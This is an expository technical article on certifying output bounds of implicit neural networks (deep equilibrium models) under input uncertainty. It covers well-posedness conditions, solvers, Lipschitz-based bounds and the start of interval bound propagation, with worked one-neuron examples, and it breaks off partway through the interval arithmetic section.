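# Certifying output bounds of implicit neural networks under input uncertainty

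## What an implicit network computes and what it means to bound its output

An implicit neural network finds its hidden state by solving an equation. A conventional, or feedforward, network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. An implicit network instead has a single layer that takes its own output as part of its input, and the hidden state is the output that the layer reproduces when it is fed back in. Much of the literature calls these networks deep equilibrium models, after a 2019 paper of that name.

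Measured inputs to a neural network are known only to within some tolerance. A sensor reading contains noise, and an image may contain changes too small for a person to notice but large enough to alter the network's output. Certifying output bounds means computing lower and upper limits that hold for the network's output on every input in a given range. *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* (Davydov, Jafarpour et al., 2022) lists three established families of methods for feedforward networks: bounds on the network's sensitivity, interval arithmetic, and convex relaxations of the activation function. Interval arithmetic, for example, normally goes through the network layer by layer. An implicit network has no sequence of layers, so researchers have had to rebuild these methods around the equation that defines it.

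### The network equation

In the notation of Davydov and colleagues, an implicit network is the pair

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),  y = Cz + c.

Here x is the vector of inputs, z the vector of n hidden units and y the vector of outputs. The matrix W contains the weights between hidden units, U the weights from inputs to hidden units, and C the weights from hidden units to outputs, while b and c are constant offsets. The activation function σ acts on each hidden unit separately. It never decreases and its slope never exceeds 1, so a change in its argument never produces a larger change in its value, or one of the opposite sign. All the guarantees below depend on this property, which holds for tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

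One can derive the equation above from a very deep network in which every layer uses the same weights and receives the original input x. Layer k + 1 computes σ(Wzₖ + Ux + b) from the previous layer's state zₖ. If the states converge as layers are added, their limit satisfies the equation, so the implicit network is the infinitely deep version of the layered one. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that the hidden layers of many sequence models converge in this way. They proposed solving the equation directly with a general root-finding routine instead of computing the layers. They used Broyden's method, a relative of Newton's method that avoids inverting a large matrix at every step. Training then needs only the solution, not the intermediate states, because implicit differentiation gives the gradient at the solution directly. This cut memory use by up to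 88% in their language-modelling experiments. They hypothesised and observed convergence but did not prove it, and they relied on transformations whose gating or normalisation keeps the values within a limited range.

A feedforward network with different weights in each layer fits the equation as well, as El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, showed. The trick is to stack the states of all layers into one long vector. Tsai, Decugis and colleagues (2022), in *State-driven Implicit Modeling for Sparsity and Robustness in Neural Networks*, work through a small case with weight matrices W₀, W₁ and W₂, in which z₁ = σ(W₀x), z₂ = σ(W₁z₁) and y = W₂z₂. With z = (z₂, z₁), and with semicolons between rows, the matrices become

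W = [0, W₁; 0, 0],  U = [0; W₀],  C = [W₂, 0].

The only non-zero block of W lies above the diagonal, and with more layers all the non-zero blocks do. The bottom row of the equation gives z₁ from x alone, the row above gives z₂ from z₁, and solving upward like this is the usual forward pass. A general implicit network may have non-zero blocks anywhere, so its hidden units can form loops, which cause the difficulties.

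The smallest network with a loop has one hidden unit. An example of this size will serve throughout:

z = ReLU(−2z + u), with the input u anywhere in [1, 2].

With W = −2, U = 1 and zero offsets, the equation is z = ReLU(−2z + u), and the output is z. If u is positive, z cannot be zero, because the right-hand side would then equal u. So −2z + u must be positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and z = −2z + u gives z = u/3. As u ranges from 1 to 2, the output ranges over exactly [1/3, 2/3].

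### Sound bounds, tight bounds and certificates

An input box sets a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of the input and contains every x within those limits. In image classification, the box usually lets each pixel's value change by at most ε. For MNIST, a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, the box has 784 dimensions. An output box sets the same kind of limits on y. It is a sound bound if it contains the output for every input in the input box. For the one-neuron network, [0, 1] is sound and [0.4, 0.6] is not, because u = 1 gives an output of 1/3.

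Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because the whole number line is a sound bound. A useful bound is also tight, meaning close to the exact output box, the smallest box that contains every output. The limits of this box are the minimum and maximum of each output coordinate over the input box. Davydov and colleagues call the rule that assigns the exact output box to each input box the tight inclusion function.

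They note that computing these minima and maxima is intractable in general. With ReLU, the difficulty comes from the number of ways the hidden units can be on or off. At any solution, each unit is either off, with value zero, or on, with value equal to its argument. If we knew which units were on, we could form the diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each of them and a 0 for each of the rest. The equation would then be linear, with solution z = (I − DW)⁻¹D(Ux + b), and finding the largest output would be a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. But the pattern changes across the input box, and n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, trained digit classifiers with only 100 hidden units, which have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns.

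Sampling can refute a proposed bound but cannot establish one, because the largest output among any number of sampled inputs is only a lower limit on the true maximum. Checking the corners of the box is also not enough in general, because an output can peak in the interior. The corners suffice in the one-neuron example because z increases steadily with u.

A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the largest score, so the order of the scores usually matters more than their values. Jafarpour and colleagues define the margin at an input as the score of the correct class minus the largest other score. The classifier is right when the margin is positive, so certifying an input means proving that the margin stays positive over the whole input box.

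A crude way to do so is to compute an output box and check that the lower limit of the correct score lies above the upper limit of every other score. This can fail even with the exact output box. Suppose the one-neuron network has two scores, y₁ = 2z for the correct class and y₂ = z for the other. Their exact limits are [2/3, 4/3] and [1/3, 2/3]. These intervals touch, so the comparison cannot rule out a tie, even though the margin y₁ − y₂ = z never falls below 1/3. The box omits the fact that both scores come from the same z. Bounding the difference between the correct score and each other score directly avoids this problem. Each difference can be treated as an output whose weights are the difference of the two corresponding rows of C.

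Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves that the class holds throughout the input box. It depends on the method as well as the network, because a loose bound can fail to certify inputs that are in fact safe. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack, which searches the box for a misclassified input. One attack that Jafarpour and colleagues use is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the network's error and brings it back into the box whenever it leaves. An input for which the attack succeeds cannot have a valid certificate, so the true share of robust inputs lies between the certified and empirical figures. A wide gap may reflect loose bounds, a weak attack, or both.

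### Why the network needs exactly one solution

All of this presumes that x determines y. This holds by construction in a feedforward network, but it may not hold in an implicit one. El Ghaoui and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single ReLU unit, z = ReLU(wz + v), where v is the combined contribution of the input and the offset. If w < 1, there is always exactly one solution, which is 0 when v ≤ 0 and v/(1 − w) when v > 0. If w = 2, there is exactly one solution only when v = 0. With v = 1, no solution exists because the right-hand side is larger than z for every z ≥ 0. With v = −1, both z = 0 and z = 1 satisfy the equation.

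A certificate is unreliable if the network's equation has no solution or more than one. If there is no solution, a solver still returns a number, but only the one it had reached when it stopped. If there are two, the answer may depend on where the solver starts, and a bound on one solution need not hold for the other. El Ghaoui and colleagues therefore call a matrix W well-posed for σ if z = σ(Wz + v) has exactly one solution for every vector v. This is slightly stronger than a particular network needs, since v only takes values of the form Ux + b, but it makes well-posedness depend only on W and σ.

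*Solve the Loop* (2026), which concerns language models built around a fixed point, assumes only that the layer is a contraction (a map that brings any two states closer together) inside a ball around some reference state. This guarantees exactly one fixed point in the ball, but others may exist outside it. That may well be enough for training a language model, but output bounds that must hold for every input in a box, and for whatever solution a solver returns, require a condition that covers the whole state space.

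### Three conditions that guarantee it

The literature on output bounds relies mostly on three conditions on W. Each is easy to check or to build into training, and each implies well-posedness. None is necessary for it, as *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (2026) also notes for the corresponding conditions for implicit networks on graphs. The choice of condition determines which bounding methods are available, and it can reduce the network's accuracy somewhat.

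The Perron-Frobenius condition comes from El Ghaoui and colleagues. Write |W| for the matrix of absolute values of the entries of W, and ρ(|W|) for its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The condition is

ρ(|W|) < 1.

Since σ never enlarges a difference, applying the layer to two states z and z′ with the same input gives new states whose gap is at most |W||z − z′| in each coordinate. After k applications the gap is at most |W|ᵏ|z − z′|, and the powers of |W| shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius of |W| is below 1. Under that condition, repeatedly applying the layer leads to the same state from any starting point, and that state is the only solution.

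For a feedforward network, |W| has non-zero blocks only above the diagonal, so all its eigenvalues are zero and the Perron-Frobenius condition for well-posedness holds however large the weights are. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026), which uses this condition to test whether its controllers are well-posed, concludes that its class of controllers includes the standard feedforward ones.

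As a training constraint the condition is awkward, because it is not convex in W. El Ghaoui and colleagues replace it by ‖W‖∞ < 1, where ‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum of |W| and is never smaller than ρ(|W|). Tsai and colleagues impose ‖W‖∞ ≤ κ for some κ between 0 and 1. This amounts to a separate limit on each row of W, so they can train the rows in parallel. The replacement is less restrictive than it looks. By the Collatz-Wielandt formula,

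ρ(|W|) = inf ‖SWS⁻¹‖∞ over all diagonal matrices S with positive entries.

If the activation function commutes with positive scaling, as ReLU does, then replacing W, U, b and C by SWS⁻¹, SU, Sb and CS⁻¹, where S is a positive diagonal matrix, rescales the hidden state but leaves every output unchanged. With a suitable S, every ReLU network with ρ(|W|) < 1 becomes an equivalent network with ‖W‖∞ < 1.

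The condition excludes strong self-inhibition, meaning large negative weights from a unit to itself. It uses the absolute values of the weights, so a weight of −2 counts as much as a weight of 2. The one-neuron example has ρ(|W|) = 2, so it fails the condition even though it has exactly one solution for every u.

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, work from the theory of monotone operators, a branch of convex analysis. They require that, for some m > 0,

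I − (W + Wᵀ)/2 ⪰ mI,

which means that the symmetric matrix on the left has no eigenvalue below m. An equivalent statement is that dᵀWd ≤ (1 − m)‖d‖² for every vector d. They call a network built to satisfy this a monDEQ, and the term "monotone network" below means the same thing.

Such a network cannot have two solutions for the same input. Suppose that z and z′ both solve the equation, and let d = z − z′. The arguments of σ then differ by Wd. Because the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, each dᵢ is either zero or has the same sign as (Wd)ᵢ and at most its size, so dᵢ(Wd)ᵢ ≥ dᵢ². Summing over i gives dᵀWd ≥ ‖d‖², which the condition allows only if d = 0. The existence of a solution is harder to prove and follows from the theory behind the splitting methods described below.

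The attraction for training is that one can write down every matrix that qualifies. Winston and Kolter prove that W satisfies the condition exactly when

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

for some square matrices A and B. The part B − Bᵀ cancels out of the symmetric part of W, and −AᵀA can only lower its eigenvalues. Training can therefore adjust A and B freely without ever leaving the permitted set. This matters because, as they report, many layers satisfy the condition under typical initialisation but W normally drifts out of the region during training if nothing holds it there. They found accuracy insensitive to m between 0.01 and 1 and used m = 1. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) presents the same formula as a recipe for training with a target margin m built in. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, measure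 states with a weighted inner product in place of the ordinary one, which gives a larger set of networks.

Jafarpour and colleagues swap Euclidean length for the largest coordinate. For a choice of positive weights η₁, …, ηₙ their condition is

μ(W) = maxᵢ ( wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |wᵢⱼ| ηⱼ/ηᵢ ) < 1.

The number μ(W) is the matrix measure of W for the weighted infinity norm, which takes the largest of the values |zᵢ|/ηᵢ. For any norm, the matrix measure is the limit of (‖I + hW‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero from above. This is the initial rate at which the norm of the identity matrix changes as one adds a small multiple of W to it. The formula looks like a row sum of |W|, except that the diagonal entries keep their signs, so the measure can be negative. With equal weights η, the condition requires the absolute values of the connections into each unit from the other units to sum to less than 1 − wᵢᵢ. The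 more strongly a unit inhibits itself, the larger these connections can be.

We prove uniqueness as before, but using only a single coordinate. Let d again be the difference between two supposed solutions, let i be the coordinate where |dᵢ|/ηᵢ is largest, and assume dᵢ > 0. The definition of μ gives (Wd)ᵢ ≤ μ(W)dᵢ < dᵢ, but the slope restriction on σ gives dᵢ ≤ (Wd)ᵢ, a contradiction.

For equal weights Jafarpour and colleagues also have a formula that produces every qualifying matrix and no others. Pick a number γ < 1 and any square matrix T, subtract from each diagonal entry of T the sum of the absolute values in its row, and add γ:

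W = T − diag(|T|1) + γI,

where 1 is the vector of ones. The total for row i in the definition of μ comes to γ + tᵢᵢ − |tᵢᵢ|, which is never above γ. If T has the structure of a (circular) convolution, W has it too, so the formula also suits image networks. They point out as well that the monotone condition is the same idea in a different norm: it says that the Euclidean matrix measure of W is at most 1 − m.

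### How the conditions overlap

The Perron-Frobenius condition implies the measure condition for a suitable choice of η. If ρ(|W|) < 1, the Collatz-Wielandt formula supplies a positive diagonal matrix S with ‖SWS⁻¹‖∞ < 1. Set ηᵢ = 1/sᵢ. Row i of the inequality then reads

|wᵢᵢ| + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |wᵢⱼ| ηⱼ/ηᵢ < 1,

and putting wᵢᵢ in place of |wᵢᵢ| can only lower the left-hand side. The converse is false, as the one-neuron example shows with μ(W) = −2 and ρ(|W|) = 2.

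The monotone and measure conditions do not contain each other. Four small matrices, again with semicolons between rows, show the possible patterns.

| W | Perron-Frobenius: spectral radius of the absolute values below 1 | Monotone: smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W above 0 | Matrix measure below 1 for some η |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | fails (2) | holds (3) | holds (−2) |
| [0, 4; 0, 0] | holds (0) | fails (−1) | holds (1/2 with η = (8, 1)) |
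| [0, 2; −2, 0] | fails (2) | holds (1) | fails (at least 2 for every η) |
| [−8, 8; 0, 0] | fails (8) | fails (about −0.66) | holds (0 with equal weights) |

The matrix [0, 4; 0, 0] describes a feedforward chain in which one unit feeds another with weight 4. The chain is stable, but the matrix fails the plain monotone condition because the off-diagonal entries of its symmetric part, both 2, are too large. The matrix does meet the condition under a weighted inner product of the kind Revay and colleagues use, for instance with weights 1 and 5 on the two units.

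In the matrix [0, 2; −2, 0], one unit excites the other, which inhibits it. These influences cancel in the symmetric part, so the monotone condition holds comfortably. The measure, however, depends only on the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries. No choice of weights helps, because the two row totals, 2η₂/η₁ and 2η₁/η₂, have a product of 4, so one of them must be at least 2.

The same matrices show that none of the three conditions is necessary. A four-unit network can consist of two unconnected pairs, with weight matrices [0, 4; 0, 0] and [0, 2; −2, 0]. Each pair has exactly one solution, so the network does too, but it fails all three conditions as stated above.

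### Computing the solution

Even when exactly one solution exists, applying the layer repeatedly can fail to find it. In the one-neuron example with u = 1, starting from z = 0, the first step gives ReLU(1) = 1 and the second gives ReLU(−1) = 0. The iteration then alternates between 0 and 1 forever and never approaches the solution, 1/3. The example does not satisfy the Perron-Frobenius condition, which would have ruled out this failure.

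Damped iteration cures the problem by moving only part of the way at each step. With a step size α between 0 and 1, it replaces z by

(1 − α)z + ασ(Wz + Ux + b).

The solutions are the same as before, since at a solution both terms are multiples of the same z. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that under the measure condition the damped map is a contraction for every α up to 1/(1 + s), where s is the strongest self-inhibition in the network (the largest of the numbers −wᵢᵢ, or zero if none is positive). At the largest permitted step, the distance to the solution, in the weighted norm, shrinks at each iteration by at least the factor

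1 − (1 − μ₊)/(1 + s),

where μ₊ is μ(W) or zero, whichever is larger. For the one-neuron example s = 2, so the largest step is 1/3 and the guaranteed factor is 2/3. Starting from z = 0, a single step lands exactly on u/3. Starting from z = 1 with u = 1, the iteration goes through 2/3 and 4/9 and reaches 1/3 at the third step. Strong self-inhibition thus remains permissible, at the price of shorter steps.

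Winston and Kolter obtain their solvers from operator splitting, a family of methods for problems that are the sum of two parts, each easy to handle by itself. Here the linear expression (I − W)z − (Ux + b) is one part and the activation function is the other. Forward-backward splitting takes a step along the linear part and then applies the activation. For ReLU the update is

z ← ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)),

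which is again damping, except that the averaging comes before the activation and not after it. It converges whenever α < 2m/L², with L the largest singular value of I − W. In the one-neuron example m and L are both 3, so any α below 2/3 works. The limit can be severe in larger networks. On a fully trained network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the method did not converge for α above 0.125.

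Peaceman-Rachford splitting alternates between applying the activation and solving a linear system with the matrix I + α(I − W). Under the monotone condition it converges for every positive α, though its speed depends heavily on α, and it typically needs fewer iterations. Solving the system requires a matrix inverse, which takes on the order of n³ operations for a dense W, but the same inverse can be reused for all iterations and inputs until W changes.

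In practice the solvers run at similar speeds. In the MNIST experiments of Jafarpour and colleagues, the forward pass took an average of 12 steps with damped iteration, 17 with Peaceman-Rachford and 10 with plain iteration. On CIFAR-10, damped iteration took 10 steps and Peaceman-Rachford took 5, but a training epoch took 75 seconds with damped iteration and 102 with Peaceman-Rachford. Each solver ran on a network trained under its own condition, so the counts reflect both the network and the solver.

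Matching the solver to the condition seems to matter more. Winston and Kolter also trained small convolutional networks with Broyden's method, the general root-finder that Bai and colleagues had used. Some of these networks had unconstrained weights, and others used the monotone formula for W. All of them diverged within the first few epochs, even with up to 300 solver iterations, although the networks with the monotone formula had a unique solution throughout.

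Iterative solvers of this kind generally return only an approximate solution. During training, Winston and Kolter stop the solver once the relative change between successive states falls below 1%. The resulting error hardly matters for predicting a digit, but a certificate has to account for it.

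## Bounds from how sensitive the network is to its input

If a network's output cannot change much faster than its input, a small input box must give a small output box. A Lipschitz constant makes this precise. It is a number L such that

‖y − y′‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′ with outputs y and y′. Suppose that every input coordinate lies within ε of a measured value x₀, and that the inequality holds when both norms take the largest coordinate (the infinity norm). Every output coordinate then lies within Lε of its value at x₀. One solves the network equation once, at x₀, to get the centre of an output box, and multiplies L by ε to get its radius.

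The advantage of this approach is that L depends only on the weights, so one computation covers every input and box size, whereas methods that work with the box itself must be rerun for each new box. For a classifier, L also gives a safe radius around each input with almost no extra computation. Every score moves by at most Lε, so the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2Lε. Jafarpour and colleagues therefore certify an input when Lε is at most half its margin, or equivalently when ε is at most the margin divided by 2L.

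For a feedforward network, the simplest valid L is the product of the layers' separate bounds. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, even if no input produces that much growth. In *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (2021), Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter point out that existing bounds weaken with depth, so it was unclear how to apply them to a network equivalent to infinitely many layers. They showed that for a monotone network, the constant m in the monotone condition gives a bound that does not depend on depth.

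### Euclidean bounds for monotone networks

The derivation extends the uniqueness proof for monotone networks to two different inputs. Let z and z′ be the hidden states for x and x′, and write d = z − z′ and e = x − x′. The arguments of σ now differ by Wd + Ue, so the slope restriction gives dᵢ(Wd + Ue)ᵢ ≥ dᵢ² for each unit. Summing over the units gives

‖d‖² ≤ dᵀWd + dᵀUe.

The monotone condition limits the first term on the right to (1 − m)‖d‖². The second is at most ‖d‖‖U‖₂‖e‖, where ‖U‖₂ is the largest singular value of U. Rearranging and then multiplying by C gives

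‖d‖ ≤ (‖U‖₂/m)‖e‖ and ‖y − y′‖ ≤ (‖C‖₂‖U‖₂/m)‖e‖.

In the one-neuron network z = ReLU(−2z + u), m is 3 and the other two factors are 1, so the bound is 1/3, which is the true slope of the solution z = u/3. The midpoint u = 1.5 gives z = 1/2, and an input radius of 1/2 becomes an output radius of 1/6. This gives the exact output box, [1/3, 2/3].

Even with an exact Lipschitz constant, the margin test can fail on an input that can be certified. For the earlier scores y₁ = 2z and y₂ = z, the margin at the midpoint is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The larger of their Lipschitz constants is 2/3, so Lε is 1/3, which is more than half the margin, and the test fails. Bounding the difference y₁ − y₂ = z directly, with its constant of 1/3, shows that the margin cannot fall below 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, which certifies the input.

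A different kind of waste comes from measuring U, W and C separately. Consider two units with W = 0, where the input reaches only the first unit and the output depends only on the second. With unit weights the product formula gives 1, although the output never changes. In *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester treat the three matrices together. Their condition for a bound L is that some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries satisfies

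2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/L)CᵀC − (1/L)ΛUUᵀΛ ≻ 0,

which means that the symmetric matrix on the left has only positive eigenvalues. To see why this suffices, multiply by d on both sides:

2dᵀΛ(I − W)d ≥ (1/L)‖Cd‖² + (1/L)‖UᵀΛd‖².

Summing the slope restriction with the entries of Λ as weights shows that the left-hand side is at most 2dᵀΛUe. That is at most (1/L)‖UᵀΛd‖² + L‖e‖², because the difference is a square. The terms with UᵀΛd cancel, which leaves ‖Cd‖² ≤ L²‖e‖², where Cd is the change in the output. In the example with two unconnected units, the condition holds for every positive L.

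The matrix Λ has to be diagonal. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues claimed that a richer family of matrices is valid for feedforward networks when all units share the same activation function, but Pauli and colleagues later found a counterexample. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* explains that two units that share an activation function can respond differently to the same change, because they generally start from different points on its curve. A bound computed with the richer family may therefore be unsound.

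### Choosing the bound before training

One could train a network under this condition by enforcing it as a constraint at each step, but the computation becomes a bottleneck at around 100 hidden units. Revay and colleagues instead give a formula for W that satisfies the condition automatically:

W = I − Ψ( CᵀC/(2L) + Ψ⁻¹UUᵀΨ⁻¹/(2L) + VᵀV + δI + N − Nᵀ ).

Here Ψ is any diagonal matrix with positive entries, V and N are any square matrices, and δ is a small positive number. Substituting this W into the condition with Λ = Ψ⁻¹ cancels the terms in C and U and leaves 2VᵀV + 2δI, which is positive. Conversely, every W that satisfies the condition has this form.

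The designer picks L, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts U, C, V, N and Ψ without constraints. The trained network has the Lipschitz bound L by construction. For given input and output weights, a smaller L enlarges the terms in C and U, which makes the units inhibit themselves more. In small image-classification experiments, Revay and colleagues found that the certified L was only slightly larger than the largest amplification their attacks produced.

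*Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo et al., 2023) shows that the formula also includes monotone networks and several popular feedforward layers with built-in Lipschitz bounds as special cases.

### From a Euclidean bound to a box

All the constants so far measure changes in the input by Euclidean length, but an input box limits each coordinate separately. If each of p coordinates may change by up to ε, the corners of the box lie at distance ε√p from its centre. A Euclidean constant L therefore guarantees only that the output changes by at most Lε√p. The factor √p is 28 for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values.

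Whether the bound needs this factor depends on the network, and the Euclidean constant alone is not enough to tell. Two linear functions of 784 pixels, both with a Euclidean constant of 1, show why. The first is the sum of all pixels divided by 28. If every pixel rises by 0.01, its output rises by 0.28, which equals the converted bound. The second returns a single pixel, so its output changes by at most 0.01, and the converted bound is 28 times too large.

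To compare a monotone network with their own on CIFAR-10, Jafarpour and colleagues multiplied the Euclidean bound of Pabbaraju and colleagues by √p. The monotone network's certified robustness in that experiment therefore depends on this conversion as well as on the network.

### Bounds in the infinity norm

Jafarpour and colleagues avoid the conversion by using the infinity norm from the start. They first prove a general result about equations of the form z = F(z, x). Let ℓ limit how fast F changes with x while z stays fixed, and let c < 1 be an upper limit on the matrix measure of the derivative of F with respect to z. The solution then moves by at most ℓ/(1 − c) times the change in x. For an implicit network they take ℓ = ‖U‖ and c = max(μ(W), 0), which gives

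L = ‖U‖‖C‖ / (1 − max(μ(W), 0)).

With equal weights η in the norm, ‖U‖ and ‖C‖ are the largest row sums of |U| and |C|. Because the formula is simple, Jafarpour and colleagues could add a convex upper bound on it to the training loss. On MNIST, a penalty weight of 10⁻⁵ reduced the Lipschitz bound by two orders of magnitude.

In the one-neuron network, μ(W) is −2, so the denominator is 1 and L = 1. The resulting output box around the midpoint value of 1/2 is [0, 1], three times as wide as the exact one. Self-inhibition does not tighten the bound because c must also cover the case where a unit is off and does not respond to z at all.

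But a unit that is off does not respond to the input either. The formula combines the input response of a unit that is on with the missing self-inhibition of a unit that is off. We can avoid this by looking at a single coordinate. Let i be the coordinate where |dᵢ|/ηᵢ is largest, and assume dᵢ > 0. The slope restriction and the definition of μ give

dᵢ ≤ (Wd + Ue)ᵢ ≤ μ(W)dᵢ + (Ue)ᵢ,

so (1 − μ(W))dᵢ ≤ (Ue)ᵢ. For the networks considered here, the bound therefore holds with μ(W) itself in the denominator, even when it is negative. In the example L falls to 1/3, which is exact.

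An output bound requires ℓ as well as a bound on how the layer responds to z. Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, redesign a large image network so that the layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to z stays below 1. This guarantees that the solver converges, and it made computation on CIFAR-10 up to 4.75 times faster. Their analysis leaves out ℓ because convergence does not depend on it. Standard network components can make a Lipschitz bound too large to be useful. Group normalisation, for example, divides by a standard deviation, with a small constant to prevent division by zero. If that constant is 10⁻⁵, the normalisation's worst-case amplification can be bounded only by about 316 times its scale parameter. Sato and Iiduka therefore subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation.

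### A separate sensitivity for each input and output

A single number treats all inputs alike and has to cover the most sensitive output. El Ghaoui and colleagues bound each coordinate separately. Let r be the vector of input radii, so that |e| ≤ r in every coordinate. Since σ never enlarges a difference,

|d| ≤ |W||d| + |U|r.

Under the Perron-Frobenius condition, the matrix I − |W| has an inverse equal to I + |W| + |W|² + …, which has no negative entries. Multiplying by it preserves the inequality:

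|d| ≤ (I − |W|)⁻¹|U|r.

The outputs then change by at most Sr, where S = |C|(I − |W|)⁻¹|U| is the sensitivity matrix. Each entry of S is the sum of the products of the absolute weights along every path from one input to one output, including paths that go round loops. For a feedforward network, this sum has finitely many terms.

Like L, S only has to be computed once, but it carries more information than L and allows a different radius for each input. If at most k inputs can change, the bound on output i is the sum of the k largest terms SᵢⱼRⱼ in row i, where Rⱼ is the radius of input j. El Ghaoui and colleagues plotted the rows of S as images for a three-layer classifier with ten outputs. Some classes were more sensitive than others, which an attacker could exploit.

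The one-neuron network fails the Perron-Frobenius condition, so the bound does not apply to it. With |W| = 2, (I − |W|)⁻¹ is −1, so the formula would give a negative radius.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (July 2026) applies the componentwise bound to controllers, where the input is a measurement and the output is the signal sent to an actuator. The bound then limits how far an error in the measurement can shift the signal, with an extra term for any direct connection between the two. One of its examples has two hidden units and the matrices

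W = [0.3, 0.2; 0.2, 0.3],  U = [1; −1],  C = [−0.7, 0.7].

The activation is a leaky ReLU, which halves negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. In the paper's calculation, the signal is −1.2174 times the measurement, so the exact sensitivity is 1.2174. The table compares this sensitivity, and that of the one-neuron network, with the values from the formulas above.

| Bound | One-neuron network (exact value 1/3) | Controller (exact value 1.2174) |
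|---|---|---|
| Euclidean product, ‖C‖₂‖U‖₂/m | 1/3 | 2.8 |
| Smallest L from the condition of Revay and colleagues | 1/3 | 1.56 |
| Infinity-norm formula of Jafarpour and colleagues | 1 | 2.8 |
| Componentwise bound of El Ghaoui and colleagues | does not apply | 2.8 |

The measurement pushes the controller's two units in opposite directions, so their effects on each other partly cancel. Only the condition of Revay and colleagues accounts for this. Its bound of 1.56 is the smallest possible for a method that assumes only that the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, since a linear activation with slope 1 would attain it. If measurements range from −1 to 1 and the actuator accepts signals between −2 and 2, a sensitivity bound of 1.56 proves that the signal always stays within the limits, but a bound of 2.8 does not.

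### Inactive neurons and local constants

A global constant has to hold everywhere, so the most sensitive region of the input space determines it. Suppose the input to the one-neuron network lies in [−2, −1] instead of [1, 2]. The unit is then off, and the output is 0 throughout the box. The Euclidean bound still gives [−1/6, 1/6], because its constant of 1/3 comes from the region where the unit is on.

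The derivative of the network shows what the global constant ignores. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ at the solution, which for ReLU is the earlier matrix of ones and zeros. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* derives the sensitivity at that point by differentiating the network equation. Without a direct connection from input to output, it is

C(I − DW)⁻¹DU.

If a unit is off, its rows in DW and DU are zero, so it neither responds to changes nor passes them on, but a global bound still counts every path through it. With many hidden units, the worst case may combine paths that are never all active in any one box. The small gaps that Revay and colleagues found show that the global constant is accurate at the highly sensitive point an attack finds, but not whether it is accurate in other boxes.

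A natural fix is to use a local Lipschitz constant, the smallest L that holds for all pairs of inputs within the given box. For the box [−2, −1] it is 0, which gives the exact answer. Davydov and colleagues note that local constants are more informative than global ones but harder to estimate. Finding which units stay off requires bounds on the hidden state z. A global bound can give a rough first box for z. Any unit whose argument stays negative throughout that box is off, so one can delete its rows from W and U and compute the bound again. This is sound, but the result is valid for only one input box, so the approach loses its main advantage.

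Even the exact local Lipschitz constant can give an output box that is too wide. Davydov and colleagues prove that for any continuous function, the width of the exact output box is at most the local Lipschitz constant times the width of the input box, measuring both widths in the infinity norm. This holds because the output coordinate with the widest range reaches its maximum at one point of the input box and its minimum at another. These points are no further apart than the width of the input box, so the two values differ by at most the local constant times that width.

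The inequality can be strict. When the input u of the one-neuron network ranges over [−1, 1], the output is 0 for negative u and u/3 for positive u, so the exact output box is [0, 1/3]. The local constant is 1/3, the larger of the two slopes. Centered on the output at the midpoint, which is 0, the resulting bound is [−1/3, 1/3]. This is twice as wide as the exact box and includes negative values, which ReLU cannot produce.

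Davydov and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to estimate the output box directly rather than through a Lipschitz constant. But the theorem compares two ideal quantities that are generally intractable to compute exactly. A box method that runs in reasonable time returns only an estimate, and the theorem does not guarantee that this estimate is tighter than a good Lipschitz bound. On the original input box [1, 2], the global Euclidean constant already gives the exact answer, so no box method can improve on it.

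## Bounds from ordinary interval arithmetic run to a fixed point

Unlike a global Lipschitz constant, interval arithmetic starts from a particular input box and computes lower and upper bounds for each hidden unit over that box. Its use in neural networks is called interval bound propagation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that although these bounds can be very loose for an arbitrary feedforward network, a network trained on them learns weights for which they are tight.

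### One layer at a time

Consider a single layer σ(Wz + b) whose input z lies between z̲ and z̄. To make a unit as large as possible, we give every input with a positive weight its upper limit and every input with a negative weight its lower limit. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ be W with its positive entries set to zero. The new limits are

lower: σ(W⁺z̲ + W⁻z̄ + b),  upper: σ(W⁺z̄ + W⁻z̲ + b).

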